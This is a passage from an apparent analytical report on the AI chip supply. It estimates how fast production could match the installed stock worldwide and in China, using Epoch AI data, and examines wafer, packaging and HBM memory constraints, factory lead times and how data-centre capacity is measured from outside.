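This total can't be added directly to the January table, because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The January table puts the cost of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for the third quarter of 2025 at $2.3 billion, but a later Epoch AI page on performance per dollar puts it at $1.17 billion. At $4,000 a chip, that is about 290,000 chips instead of 575,000. Applying the cut to every quarter lowers the September stock to about 16.0 million H100e and the quarter's production to 3.7 million. The matching time barely changes, because the stock and production both fall.

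The June 2026 stock of about 32 million is an estimate, calculated by multiplying a corrected June 2025 stock of 12.3 million by 2.6. It implies that factories added roughly 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. If output rose 26% from the first quarter to the second, they added about 6.3 million in the second quarter.

| End of | Stock (H100e) | Latest quarter's production | Matching time if flat | Matching time at 2.5× a year |
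|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, January table | 16.5 million | 3.9 million | 12.7 months | 8.9 months |
| September 2025, after the Amazon cut | 16.0 million | 3.7 million | 12.9 months | 9.0 months |
| December 2025 | 20.5 million | 4.5 million | 13.6 months | 9.3 months |
| June 2026, reconstructed | 32 million | 6.3 million | 15 months | 10 months |

The matching time has been rising slowly because the stock has been growing faster than production. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, while the amount of new computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. The stock is catching up with the surge of earlier years. If growth held steady at 2.5 times a year, the matching time at flat production would settle at 13 months, and at 2.2 times a year it would settle at 15 months.

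That difference is weak evidence. If production had followed the 2.5-fold trend from the last quarter of 2025, it would have reached 7.1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026, and the flat-production time would be 13.4 months. The lower figure of 6.3 million comes from subtracting one large estimate from another, so small errors in either change it a lot. There may also have been a real lull between Nvidia's chip generations.

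### Chips, watts and capacity to serve agents

The same calculation in other units gives very different answers for September 2025. The last column shows the result if each measure keeps growing at the previous year's pace.

| Unit | Stock | Latest quarter's production | Growth over a year | Matching time if flat | Matching time if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 16.5 million | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 12.7 months | 8.6 months |
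| Rated watts | 10.9 GW | 2.12 GW | 2.0× | 15.5 months | 11.1 months |
| Chips | 19.3 million | 2.70 million | 1.2× | 21.4 months | 18.6 months |

All three rows describe the same chips, but the answers differ because new chips are faster than old ones and draw more power. Chips in the stock averaged 0.86 H100e each, while chips sold that quarter averaged 1.44, or 1.68 times as much. Dividing the 21.4 months for chips by 1.68 gives the 12.7 months for H100e. The same calculation works for power, since new chips averaged 783 watts and chips in the stock averaged 564.

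Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports 11.8 gigawatts for the chips alone, from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, and 29.6 gigawatts with cooling, networking and other overheads. The January table also totals 11.8 gigawatts if its incomplete fourth quarter is included, so the Stanford figure is probably not independent evidence. The overhead doesn't affect the matching time if it is proportionally the same for old and new chips, because it then multiplies S and F equally.

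The AI computing power sold each quarter doubles roughly every nine months. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, applies that doubling time to the number of AI chips in the world instead, and has it growing from about 20 million to 200 million by the end of 2028. If the number of chips sold kept growing only 1.2 times a year, the world would have roughly 60 million by then.

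Chip sales have probably sped up since, because Nvidia could no longer raise its output by switching from Hopper to Blackwell. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia spending by its chip prices gives about 15% more GPUs in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third. Even if all makers kept increasing production at that rate, the total would be about 100 million chips at the end of 2028. If the article's "chips" are H100 equivalents, its starting figure is too low, because the stock had reached about 32 million H100 equivalents by June 2026.

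New production matches the installed stock sooner when both are measured by their capacity to serve AI agents. Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in this capacity over a year has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales grew smoothly in between, the latest quarter provided about 29% of all the agentic capacity ever sold, compared with about 20% of all the H100e. If production stayed at that quarter's level, it would match the stock in about 10 months, compared with 15 months when measured in H100e.

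This advantage will probably shrink. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 73% of agentic capacity but only half of peak arithmetic, so most of the gain from replacing weaker chips had already happened. Epoch AI expects growth to slow partly for this reason. In its model, a single GB300 GPU has 8 times the capacity of an H200, but a Rubin-generation VR200 has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

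### Retirement, and doubling the chips in use

The estimates so far don't account for old chips being retired. That is correct for estimating how long factories would need to make as many chips as now exist, for example to replace them after a disaster. Doubling the number of chips in use would take longer, because some new chips would replace retired ones.

Suppose operators retire a constant fraction δ of the stock each year. The stock in use after t years is then

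F ÷ (g + δ) × e^(gt) + (S − F ÷ (g + δ)) × e^(−δt)

and the doubling time of the chips in use is the value of t at which this reaches 2S. If production is flat, it only gets there if F is greater than 2 × δ × S. Otherwise retirements catch up with production before the stock has doubled. With the January table's figures:

| Share of stock retired per year | Time to double if production is flat | Time to double at 2.5× a year |
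|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 months | 8.9 months |
| 20% (average life of 5 years) | 18.9 months | 10.4 months |
| 33% (average life of 3 years) | 28.6 months | 11.6 months |

Growth in production offsets most of the delay caused by chips going out of use. If chips last three years on average and production is flat, doubling the number in use takes more than twice as long as producing as many chips as are already in use. With 2.5-fold growth in production, doubling takes less than three months longer.

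The assumption that operators retire a constant fraction of their chips each year is pessimistic for a stock this young. It implies that they retire a third of their new Blackwells within a year, but they are most likely to retire their oldest chips, and chips sold before October 2023 made up only about 6% of the H100e in the table. If every chip lasted exactly three years, doubling the chips in use under flat production would take about 13.4 months, compared with 28.6 in the table. The real figure lies between the two, depending on how many chips fail early and how many operators replace working chips with better ones.

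If production stayed flat and every chip lasted three years, the chips made in 2025 would leave service in 2028, and the stock would level off at three years' production, about 47 million H100e. If chips lasted five years, it would level off at 78 million.

Old chips also provide a shrinking share of computing power while they are still running. In Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia, which grows 2.3 times a year, older generations tend to provide less than half of all computing power about four years after they are introduced. Chips sold before October 2023 were 12% of the number sold, twice their share of H100e, so retirement affects the time to double the number of chips in use more than the time to double their computing power.

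### One country: China

The formulas also work for one country, as long as S and F describe the same thing. For China they often don't. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter that reprints press coverage of the chip industry, carries an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Huawei, the main domestic maker, was producing about 132,000 a quarter:

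1,160,000 ÷ 132,000 ≈ 8.8 quarters ≈ 26 months

This is almost twice as long as the world took at the same date. Most of the difference comes from imports. Epoch AI builds the Chinese figure from all of Huawei's Ascend chips and the Nvidia chips sold to China, which include the versions designed to satisfy US export rules and the A100s sold before the rules took effect. In the January table, Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 come to about 0.71 million H100e, or 61% of China's total. Huawei could match its own past output in 16 months, and the imported chips add another 10. In general,

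time to match the whole stock = time to match the home-made part ÷ home-made share of the stock

so 16 ÷ 0.61 gives 26 months. A country that had imported nine tenths of its chips would need ten times as long as its own production history suggests. No factory inside the country ever made the imported chips, so domestic production never had to be large enough to supply them.

Imports also let the Chinese stock grow quickly, from roughly 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million two years later. It multiplied by about 2.2 each year, doubling every 11 months. If imports stopped, Huawei alone would need 26 months to produce as much as the existing stock. If some imports continue, the doubling time will be between 11 and 26 months.

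Flat production is a pessimistic assumption for Huawei. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the company's plans, that Huawei expected to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 volume. If its output of computing power doubled every year, new production would equal the stock in 16 months instead of 26.

Cambricon, another Chinese maker, sold only about 7,000 H100e a quarter in 2025, which shortens the 26-month wait by a little over a month. Other Chinese designers' chips are missing from both S and F. To halve the wait, these companies together would have to make about as much computing power as Huawei does, and the missing part of the stock would have to be small.

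The size of the stock is a much bigger problem, because Epoch AI's figure of 1.16 million excludes smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e in total, including chips bought, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad. Huawei would take more than five years to match that at its 2025 pace, or a little over two years if its output doubled annually.

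In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino also reached about 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI services and training need. This agreement provides limited support because his result depends heavily on how much of the fleet's capacity he assumes is in use. He divided a minimum of 558,000 H100e by an average use of 20% across the whole fleet. Average use of 30% would give 1.9 million and 10% would give 5.6 million, and he considers that whole range plausible.

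A third figure falls between the other two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database of customs records and domestic production in which about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. A tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e, whereas 1.16 million is under 6%. With flat production, Huawei would need nearly four years to make 2 million H100e.

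S should include rented chips if the concern is that foreign governments could cut off Chinese access to overseas data centres, because domestic production would then have to replace those chips. It should exclude them if the question is how quickly the hardware inside China could double.

### How errors carry through

With flat production, overestimating the stock by 10% makes the matching time 10% too long. An error in production has an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. Growth reduces both effects, because much of the new supply arrives late, when production is higher. If production grows 2.5 times a year, a 10% error in either the stock S or production F changes the matching time by about 7%, and a 10% error in the growth factor g changes it by less than 3%.

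The matching time at 2.5-fold growth is less uncertain than a range of 6.5 to 11.8 months, which assumes that the stock is right and the production figure is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, about as much as Epoch AI's intervals for single chips allow. The real range is narrower because errors in single chips partly cancel when they are added up, and because S and F are estimated from the same prices. If Epoch AI's price for every Nvidia chip were 10% too high, its counts of old and new chips would be too low by the same proportion, and S ÷ F would not change.

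Errors in the estimates change the flat-production time only if they affect new chips differently from old ones. Adjusting Epoch AI's Blackwell and Hopper counts to Nvidia's own totals raises production in the third quarter of 2025 by about 10% but the stock by only 4%, which shortens the flat-production time from 12.7 months to 12.1. The Amazon cut lengthened it by 0.2 months, even though it halved one company's output.

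For the world as a whole, the growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty because nobody can measure future growth, even though the formula is least sensitive to it. Going from 2.5-fold annual growth to none lengthens the matching time by almost four months, a larger change than any correction to the sales data has made so far. Growth of 1.5 times a year would give 10.6 months, and the answer stays between about 8 and 13 months unless production falls. For China, the stock is the larger source of uncertainty, because the available estimates of it differ by a factor of 2.4. At 2.8 million H100e, the stock is so large relative to Huawei's output that a 10% error in either the stock or the growth rate changes the matching time by about 5%.

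## Production growth measured from wafers, packaging and memory

Sales records show how many chips customers have bought, but measuring how close factories are to their maximum output requires counting what goes into the chips. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset does this for 2024 and 2025, covering the four largest American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. For each quarter, Epoch AI estimates the world's output of processor wafers from the 3- and 5-nanometre generations of manufacturing, CoWoS packaging and HBM, then calculates what share of each those designers' chips needed.

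### Estimating supply and need

TSMC reports its wafer revenue for each generation, so dividing by an estimated price gives a number of wafers. TSMC makes about 90% of such wafers, and scaling up gives the world total. For 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025:

TSMC's wafers = $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000

world supply = 400,000 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 445,000

SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000, and its figures for the other quarters of 2025 are also a little lower than Epoch AI's. One likely reason is that Epoch AI uses the same price in every quarter, although prices vary by customer and process.

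Assuming a fixed wafer price would cause larger errors in 2026. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported in June that TSMC's 3-nanometre output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a near-transcript of the company's October earnings call, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion and puts 3-nanometre chips at 33% of wafer revenue. If wafers made up about 85% of total revenue, as in late 2025, 3-nanometre wafers brought in $13.1 billion, which at $20,000 each would mean 218,000 wafers a month. TSMC probably didn't raise output by 25% in one summer, so the average price has more likely risen, perhaps to around $25,000.

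TSMC publishes nothing about its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year, draws a straight line between them and adds up the resulting monthly figures.

| End of | CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC | Growth over the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026, expected | 90,000 to 110,000 | 1.4× |

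Epoch AI measures memory supply in dollars. Micron put the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split those years into quarters, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated share of the market. Revenue is a reasonable measure of supply only while prices are stable. Prices jumped in 2026, so anyone who extends the series will have to separate price increases from growth in the amount of memory.

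The other half of the calculation is what each chip needs:

processor wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, appears in all three lines because a failed package usually ruins the die and memory that TSMC has already attached.

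Factory data run roughly a quarter ahead of sales data because chips use up their inputs well before they are sold. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale, so it assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory for the chips sold in each quarter to the previous quarter.

Sales counts leave out chips that factories make but that don't sell, or don't sell yet. Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025, and Reuters reported that it held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. Together these equal roughly 0.8 million H100e, which would add about 6% to the computing power that all makers sold in 2025.

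The factory method takes its chip counts from the same sales estimates as earlier calculations, so it doesn't measure output independently. It does add an upper limit, because if the sales estimates required more packaging than TSMC had, at least one of the figures would be wrong. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs. For full-year 2025, the four designers' estimated use of CoWoS almost never exceeded supply, and their estimated use of HBM exceeded supply in about 5% of runs. JP Morgan's estimate of Nvidia's packaging in 2024, 192,000 wafers, is close to Epoch AI's 187,000. The gap is larger for Google in 2025 (96,000 against 81,000), but JP Morgan counts everything that Broadcom orders, which may include chips for Meta.

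### From packaging wafers to chips

Converting wafers into chips requires the number of packages that fit on a wafer, which neither TSMC nor the designers disclose. Epoch AI's totals allow a rough figure for one chip, Amazon's Trainium2. Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5% of the supply, and all four designers together used 87%:

all CoWoS wafers in 2025 = 377,000 ÷ 0.585 ≈ 644,000

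four designers' wafers = 0.87 × 644,000 ≈ 561,000

Amazon's wafers = 561,000 − 377,000 (Nvidia) − 81,000 (Google) − 55,000 (AMD) ≈ 48,000

Epoch AI's quarterly Trainium2 figures, shifted by the eight-week lag, imply that about 1.2 million of those chips went through packaging in 2025, or 25 good chips per wafer. Trainium2 uses the mature version of CoWoS, which has a yield of 95% to 99%, so a wafer holds about 26 packages. Rounding in the 87% alone could change the number of good chips per wafer to between 24 and 27.

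The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 were in packaging from about May to July, when TSMC's capacity averaged some 54,000 wafers a month. The four designers were using about 84% of it. If every package had been the size of a Trainium2:

54,000 wafers × 12 months × 0.84 × 26 packages × 0.97 yield ≈ 13.7 million chips a year

The sales estimates are much lower. After the cut to Trainium2 and excluding Huawei, whose chips TSMC doesn't package, the four designers sold about 2.2 million chips that quarter, a rate of 9 million a year.

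Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's packages, which are much bigger. If Nvidia's share of the packaging lines in those months was near its yearly average, it used about 95,000 wafers for the 1.03 million GPUs it sold in the quarter, or 11 GPUs per wafer. Including the H200s that Nvidia probably added to inventory that quarter raises this to 14. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2024 gives about 25 GPUs per wafer, because the Hopper chips Nvidia was selling then have one large die and Blackwell has two.

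From 2024 to 2025, Nvidia's use of packaging wafers grew by a factor of about 2.3 and the total computing power of the GPUs it sold grew by a factor of 2.9, but the number of GPUs didn't grow at all. Each wafer carried about 20 H100e of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Growth in packaging capacity is therefore a bad guide to growth in the number of chips, and it somewhat understates growth in their computing power.

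C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company was producing packages five times the size of a reticle field and planned to reach nine and then fourteen times, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A reticle field is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer can hold at most 16 packages at five times that size, 9 at nine times and 5 at fourteen times. Fewer fit in practice because rectangles leave unused space at the wafer's round edge. As packages grow, a line that processes the same number of wafers will produce fewer packages, and each will need enough extra computing power to make up for it.

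### What AI chips take from each supply

Epoch AI's first analysis found that the four designers consumed over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Its fuller quarterly model lowers these shares to about 87%, 90% and 10%. Both analyses estimate that the designers used nearly the same amounts, but the first gave higher shares because it compared 2025's chips with supply from several months earlier, when factories were making less.

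Growth in AI chips' use of an input equals growth in the world's supply of that input multiplied by growth in AI chips' share of the supply. The table shows both factors for 2024 to 2025.

| Input | World supply | Four designers' share | Their spending on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | 1.5× | 7.1% to 10% | $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 1.8× | over 80% to 87% | $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion |
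| HBM | 1.9× | 66% to 90% | $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion |

AI designers used about 2.2 times as many processor wafers as the year before, while world supply grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came from buying a larger share of TSMC's existing output. Phones, PCs and network equipment use the same wafers, and Apple alone probably takes more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined. AI chips earn so much per wafer that their designers can outbid phone makers, and wafers can shift to AI chips within months because the factory already exists.

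The four designers' chips already use 90% of HBM, so taking the rest would increase their supply by at most 11%. After that, their memory supply can grow only as fast as total HBM output. Memory makers can raise that output by switching over some of the wafers they now use for ordinary memory chips (DRAM), because both use the same kind. Micron expects its DRAM shipments to grow by a low-to-mid-twenties percentage in each of the next two years, with HBM growing faster than the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (2026). But HBM4 takes up more wafer capacity than its predecessor, according to 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* (2026).

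A slow-growing memory supply matters because recent Nvidia chips have brought no steady improvement in how much computing power they get from a gigabyte:

| Chip | HBM | H100e per chip | Gigabytes per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1.00 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.00 | 141 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 2.53 | 76 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.53 | 114 |

With a fixed supply of memory, manufacturers can make a third fewer B300s than B200s, and the B300s provide a third less 8-bit arithmetic in total. When memory is the scarce input, the choice between the two chips therefore affects how fast H100e can grow. Buyers accept less arithmetic because serving long requests depends on memory. Designers have also used faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, much faster than H100e.

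Processor wafers leave more room for growth. At the 2025 pace, the four designers' share would grow 1.4 times a year and take nearly seven years to rise from 10% to 100%. However, Nvidia's Rubin chips are moving to the 3-nanometre generation, which has a smaller supply. If all the AI wafers of 2025 had been 3-nanometre ones, they would have taken about 27% of that generation's supply, and the same pace would exhaust it in under four years. Demand from other customers would limit the share long before then. Once the share stops rising, wafers for AI can grow only as fast as the total, which grew 1.5 times in 2025. Sustaining even that rate requires new plants.

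### How the tightest step moved

Packaging was initially the tightest constraint. The four designers used an estimated 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines faster than the designers filled them, so the designers' share of capacity fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed near 85% for the rest of the year.

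By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM by value rose from 64–68% through 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% by the end of that year. Their share was lower in 2024 partly because Chinese companies were buying a lot of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls took effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May, describes memory as the main constraint and likely to remain so through 2027.

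A high share doesn't prove a shortage. HBM has almost no use outside AI chips, so AI designers would take nearly all of it even if memory makers had idle production lines. Epoch AI cautions that the share the four designers don't use mixes purchases by companies it doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, with idle capacity and errors in its own estimates. The quarterly shares are least reliable in the quarters that matter most. Estimated CoWoS use in the first quarter of 2025 is so close to supply that small errors would push it above supply, and the 97% share for HBM depends on assigning most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that one quarter.

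Prices and company behaviour give better evidence that memory was scarce. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year by the second half of 2025, and Nvidia was building up its stock of components. Epoch AI found that memory's share of AI chip production costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Much of memory's rise came from using more memory per chip, so it is weaker evidence of scarcity than the suppliers selling out.

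### What limits output in late 2026

Memory is still in short supply, and suppliers expect it to stay that way. In its October results, SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take years to build. The company told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that memory supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Customers have committed to over 75% of Micron's 2027 output, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026).

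The evidence for Samsung is older and indirect. Epoch AI described all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out in May 2026. The bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue by the third quarter, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026). Customers that SK Hynix was turning away would presumably have bought any spare HBM Samsung had at that point.

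These companies have reason to overstate a shortage. SK Hynix earned an operating margin of 80% in the quarter, and it can sign contracts at high prices more easily if customers believe memory will stay scarce. Customers also tend to order more than they need during a shortage, so SK Hynix's claim that requests are more than twice what it can supply may overstate demand. The financial commitments of $32 billion from Micron's long-term customers are stronger evidence, because most of that is cash deposits.

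According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK Hynix confirmed that some customers also want stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12, so that a limited supply can equip more accelerators. The same number of memory chips makes 1.5 times as many 8-high stacks as 12-high ones. Each stack holds less, though the next version of HBM4 recovers much of the loss by storing more in every layer. Shorter stacks would let H100e grow faster than the memory supply, but the accelerators would be worse at holding long requests in memory. The capacity to serve AI agents, which has recently grown much faster than H100e, would lose some of that growth advantage.

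TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) argues instead that the bottleneck has moved from capacity to certification. Nvidia must approve each supplier's HBM4 before using it, and in June it approved all three, with 60% to 70% of the orders reportedly going to SK Hynix. Certification explains which suppliers win Nvidia's orders, but it limits the total number of chips only if suppliers can't sell the memory Nvidia rejects to Google or AMD. There is little sign of that, since every supplier is sold out.

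Processor wafers have become scarce too. In June, Wei said that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck and that supply was "a little bit tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all still in short supply. On 4 December, at a groundbreaking in Arizona, Wei told customers "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. He was joking, but Lisa Su, who runs AMD, asked for more when she spoke at the event. Wei blamed his equipment suppliers, including ASML, for delivering too few machines. 聯合新聞網's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了* adds that the toolmakers are themselves short of memory chips and power-management chips, so the memory shortage is delaying the machines needed to ease it.

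Wei's remark applies to all of TSMC's customers, so it doesn't show that AI designers have run out of wafers. They can still win wafers from other customers. Chen reported that Amazon had recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity. On its October call, TSMC put its high-performance computing business (AI chips, server processors and networking chips) at 68% of revenue after growing 22% in one quarter, against 10% for phones. Wei also said that higher component prices were hurting sales of cheaper consumer devices, which frees some wafers for AI.

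Packaging is now probably less scarce than wafers or memory. TechSoda, citing the market research firm TrendForce, reports that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand narrows from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% at the end of the year. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that the company would ensure enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A 10% gap is still a shortage, so reports of packaging as a bottleneck continued into December. Intel is preparing a rival packaging method for customers' 2027 products. The evidence on what limits AI chips in particular points most strongly to memory, because it is the only input that buyers are redesigning their chips to use less of.

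### Lead times

How fast output can respond depends on which step needs expanding.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From a finished processor wafer to a sold chip | about 10 weeks (8 to 14) |
| Packaging, including final assembly and testing | about 8 weeks (6 to 10) |
| Adding packaging lines | within about 18 months |
| Building a processor factory | about 15 to 20 months after the decision, at best |
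| Building a memory factory | about 2 years to a usable building, then several quarters to full output |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's model and overlap, because the 10 weeks include packaging as well as testing the wafer and cutting it up. Fabrication happens earlier, and Epoch AI dated it in its first analysis to about 16 weeks before a chip ships. An order that existing lines can handle therefore takes several months to turn into chips, even with no shortages.

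The figure for packaging lines is an inference from how plans changed. In mid-2025, analysts expected a much smaller expansion by the end of 2026 than TSMC was on track for in mid-2026, so most of the extra lines must come from decisions made in between.

In October 2026 TSMC said it had decided to add a 3-nanometre processor factory in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. This is probably fast, because the site already has TSMC factories around it. In Arizona, where TSMC started from nothing, it broke ground on its first factory in 2021 and on its fifth five years later, when Wei was still asking for machines. The second Arizona building was complete by October 2026 and TSMC was installing machines there, but production won't begin until the third quarter of 2027, most of a year later.

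Converting old lines is quicker than building new ones, and TSMC is switching some 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work. Blackwell uses the 5-nanometre family, so the switch reduces capacity for today's main AI chips to make room for the next ones. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a generation once it reached the planned level, but it is now adding three 3-nanometre factories, one each in Tainan, Arizona and Japan. It has just decided on a fourth, also in Tainan.

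Memory production takes the longest to expand. Micron raised its construction spending for the fiscal year that began in September 2026, and Mehrotra said most of the increase would speed up the supply of cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) from late 2028 onwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). New memory factories then need several quarters to reach full output, so what Micron spends now will add little output before 2029. Before then, Micron expects its HBM packaging plant in Singapore to start production in early 2027 and its Tongluo factory in Taiwan to ship in quantity by mid-2027. SK Hynix expects its newest plant, M15X, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026.

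SK Hynix is cutting part of the wait by putting up the shells of its next factories early. It will open the cleanrooms in stages and add equipment as demand requires. Building early means the slowest part of the work will already be finished if demand holds up. The risk is some empty halls, which cost much less than idle machines.

At recent growth rates, it takes nine or ten months to produce as many chips as are now installed. The lead time for any new factory is longer than that, so nearly all of those chips will come from plants that already exist or are receiving their machines now. A factory that a company decides to build today can only add to production after that.

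### How capacity forecasts have fared

In June 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher covering the electronics supply chain, projected that TSMC would reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. It expected Nvidia's growth to slow and US export rules to cut sales to China, and it thought a shortage in 2026 was unlikely. By mid-2026, TrendForce was projecting 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. The midpoint of that range is 48% higher than DIGITIMES's projection.

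DIGITIMES forecast growth of 26%, or 18,000 extra wafers a month, which implies about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. That starting point is in the middle of the range that analysts later settled on, but the forecast expansion was too small, as TrendForce's numbers imply 50,000 to 70,000 extra wafers a month. DIGITIMES was also wrong about demand, since its own reporter found CoWoS in short supply in September 2026 despite the much larger expansion.

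The error in a whole year's output is smaller than the error in December's capacity, because most of the additional lines arrive late. On straight-line growth from 70,000 wafers a month:

DIGITIMES, 2026 = (70,000 + 88,000) ÷ 2 × 12 ≈ 948,000 wafers

TrendForce, 2026 = (70,000 + 130,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 1,200,000 wafers

That is a miss of 27%. From about 644,000 wafers in 2025, the first path is growth of 1.5 times and the second 1.9 times. The sales estimates, which have H100e growing about 2.5 times a year, fit the second path more easily. On that path, more computing power per wafer or fuller use of the lines would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.3, which is about what Nvidia gained per wafer when it switched to Blackwell. On the first path, the remaining factor would be 1.7. This supports TrendForce only weakly, because the sales record to mid-2026 reflects packaging done by about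 April, before most of the year's new lines opened.

TrendForce's number is also a projection for the end of 2026, and no audited figure can settle the question while TSMC keeps its packaging capacity secret. Epoch AI assumes 90,000 to 110,000 wafers for the same date, and the lower end of that range is barely above the DIGITIMES forecast. A model using Epoch AI's assumption would have packaging capacity growing about 1.6 times in 2026.

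Chipmakers have also pushed back their forecasts of when the memory shortage will end. They had earlier expected it to last until 2028, but by October 2026 SK Hynix was talking about 2030, and Mehrotra said that Micron could not see when supply and demand would balance. SK Hynix's managers added that more investment and factories would not automatically increase supply, because each new kind of HBM takes more production steps and finer processes now yield smaller gains in output.

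## From chips sold to chips running in data centres

Sales and factory figures cover chips only up to their sale, before the buyer installs them. Few companies publish how many of their chips are running, so outsiders estimate the number from what they can see of the data centres.

### Measuring data centres from outside

Epoch AI finds AI data centres through company announcements, news reports and permits, then studies satellite images of them. Large AI sites usually have cooling units with fans outside the walls, rows of diesel generators for backup and a substation nearby, which together distinguish them from warehouses. While locating part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

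The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power, because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

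Power then has to be turned into chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (rated watts per chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network, and comes from the specifications of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. A B200 therefore needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a building holds, so it infers them from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips start running one quarter after their sale. Its computing-power figures therefore can't be used to test how long installation takes, because they already assume a delay.

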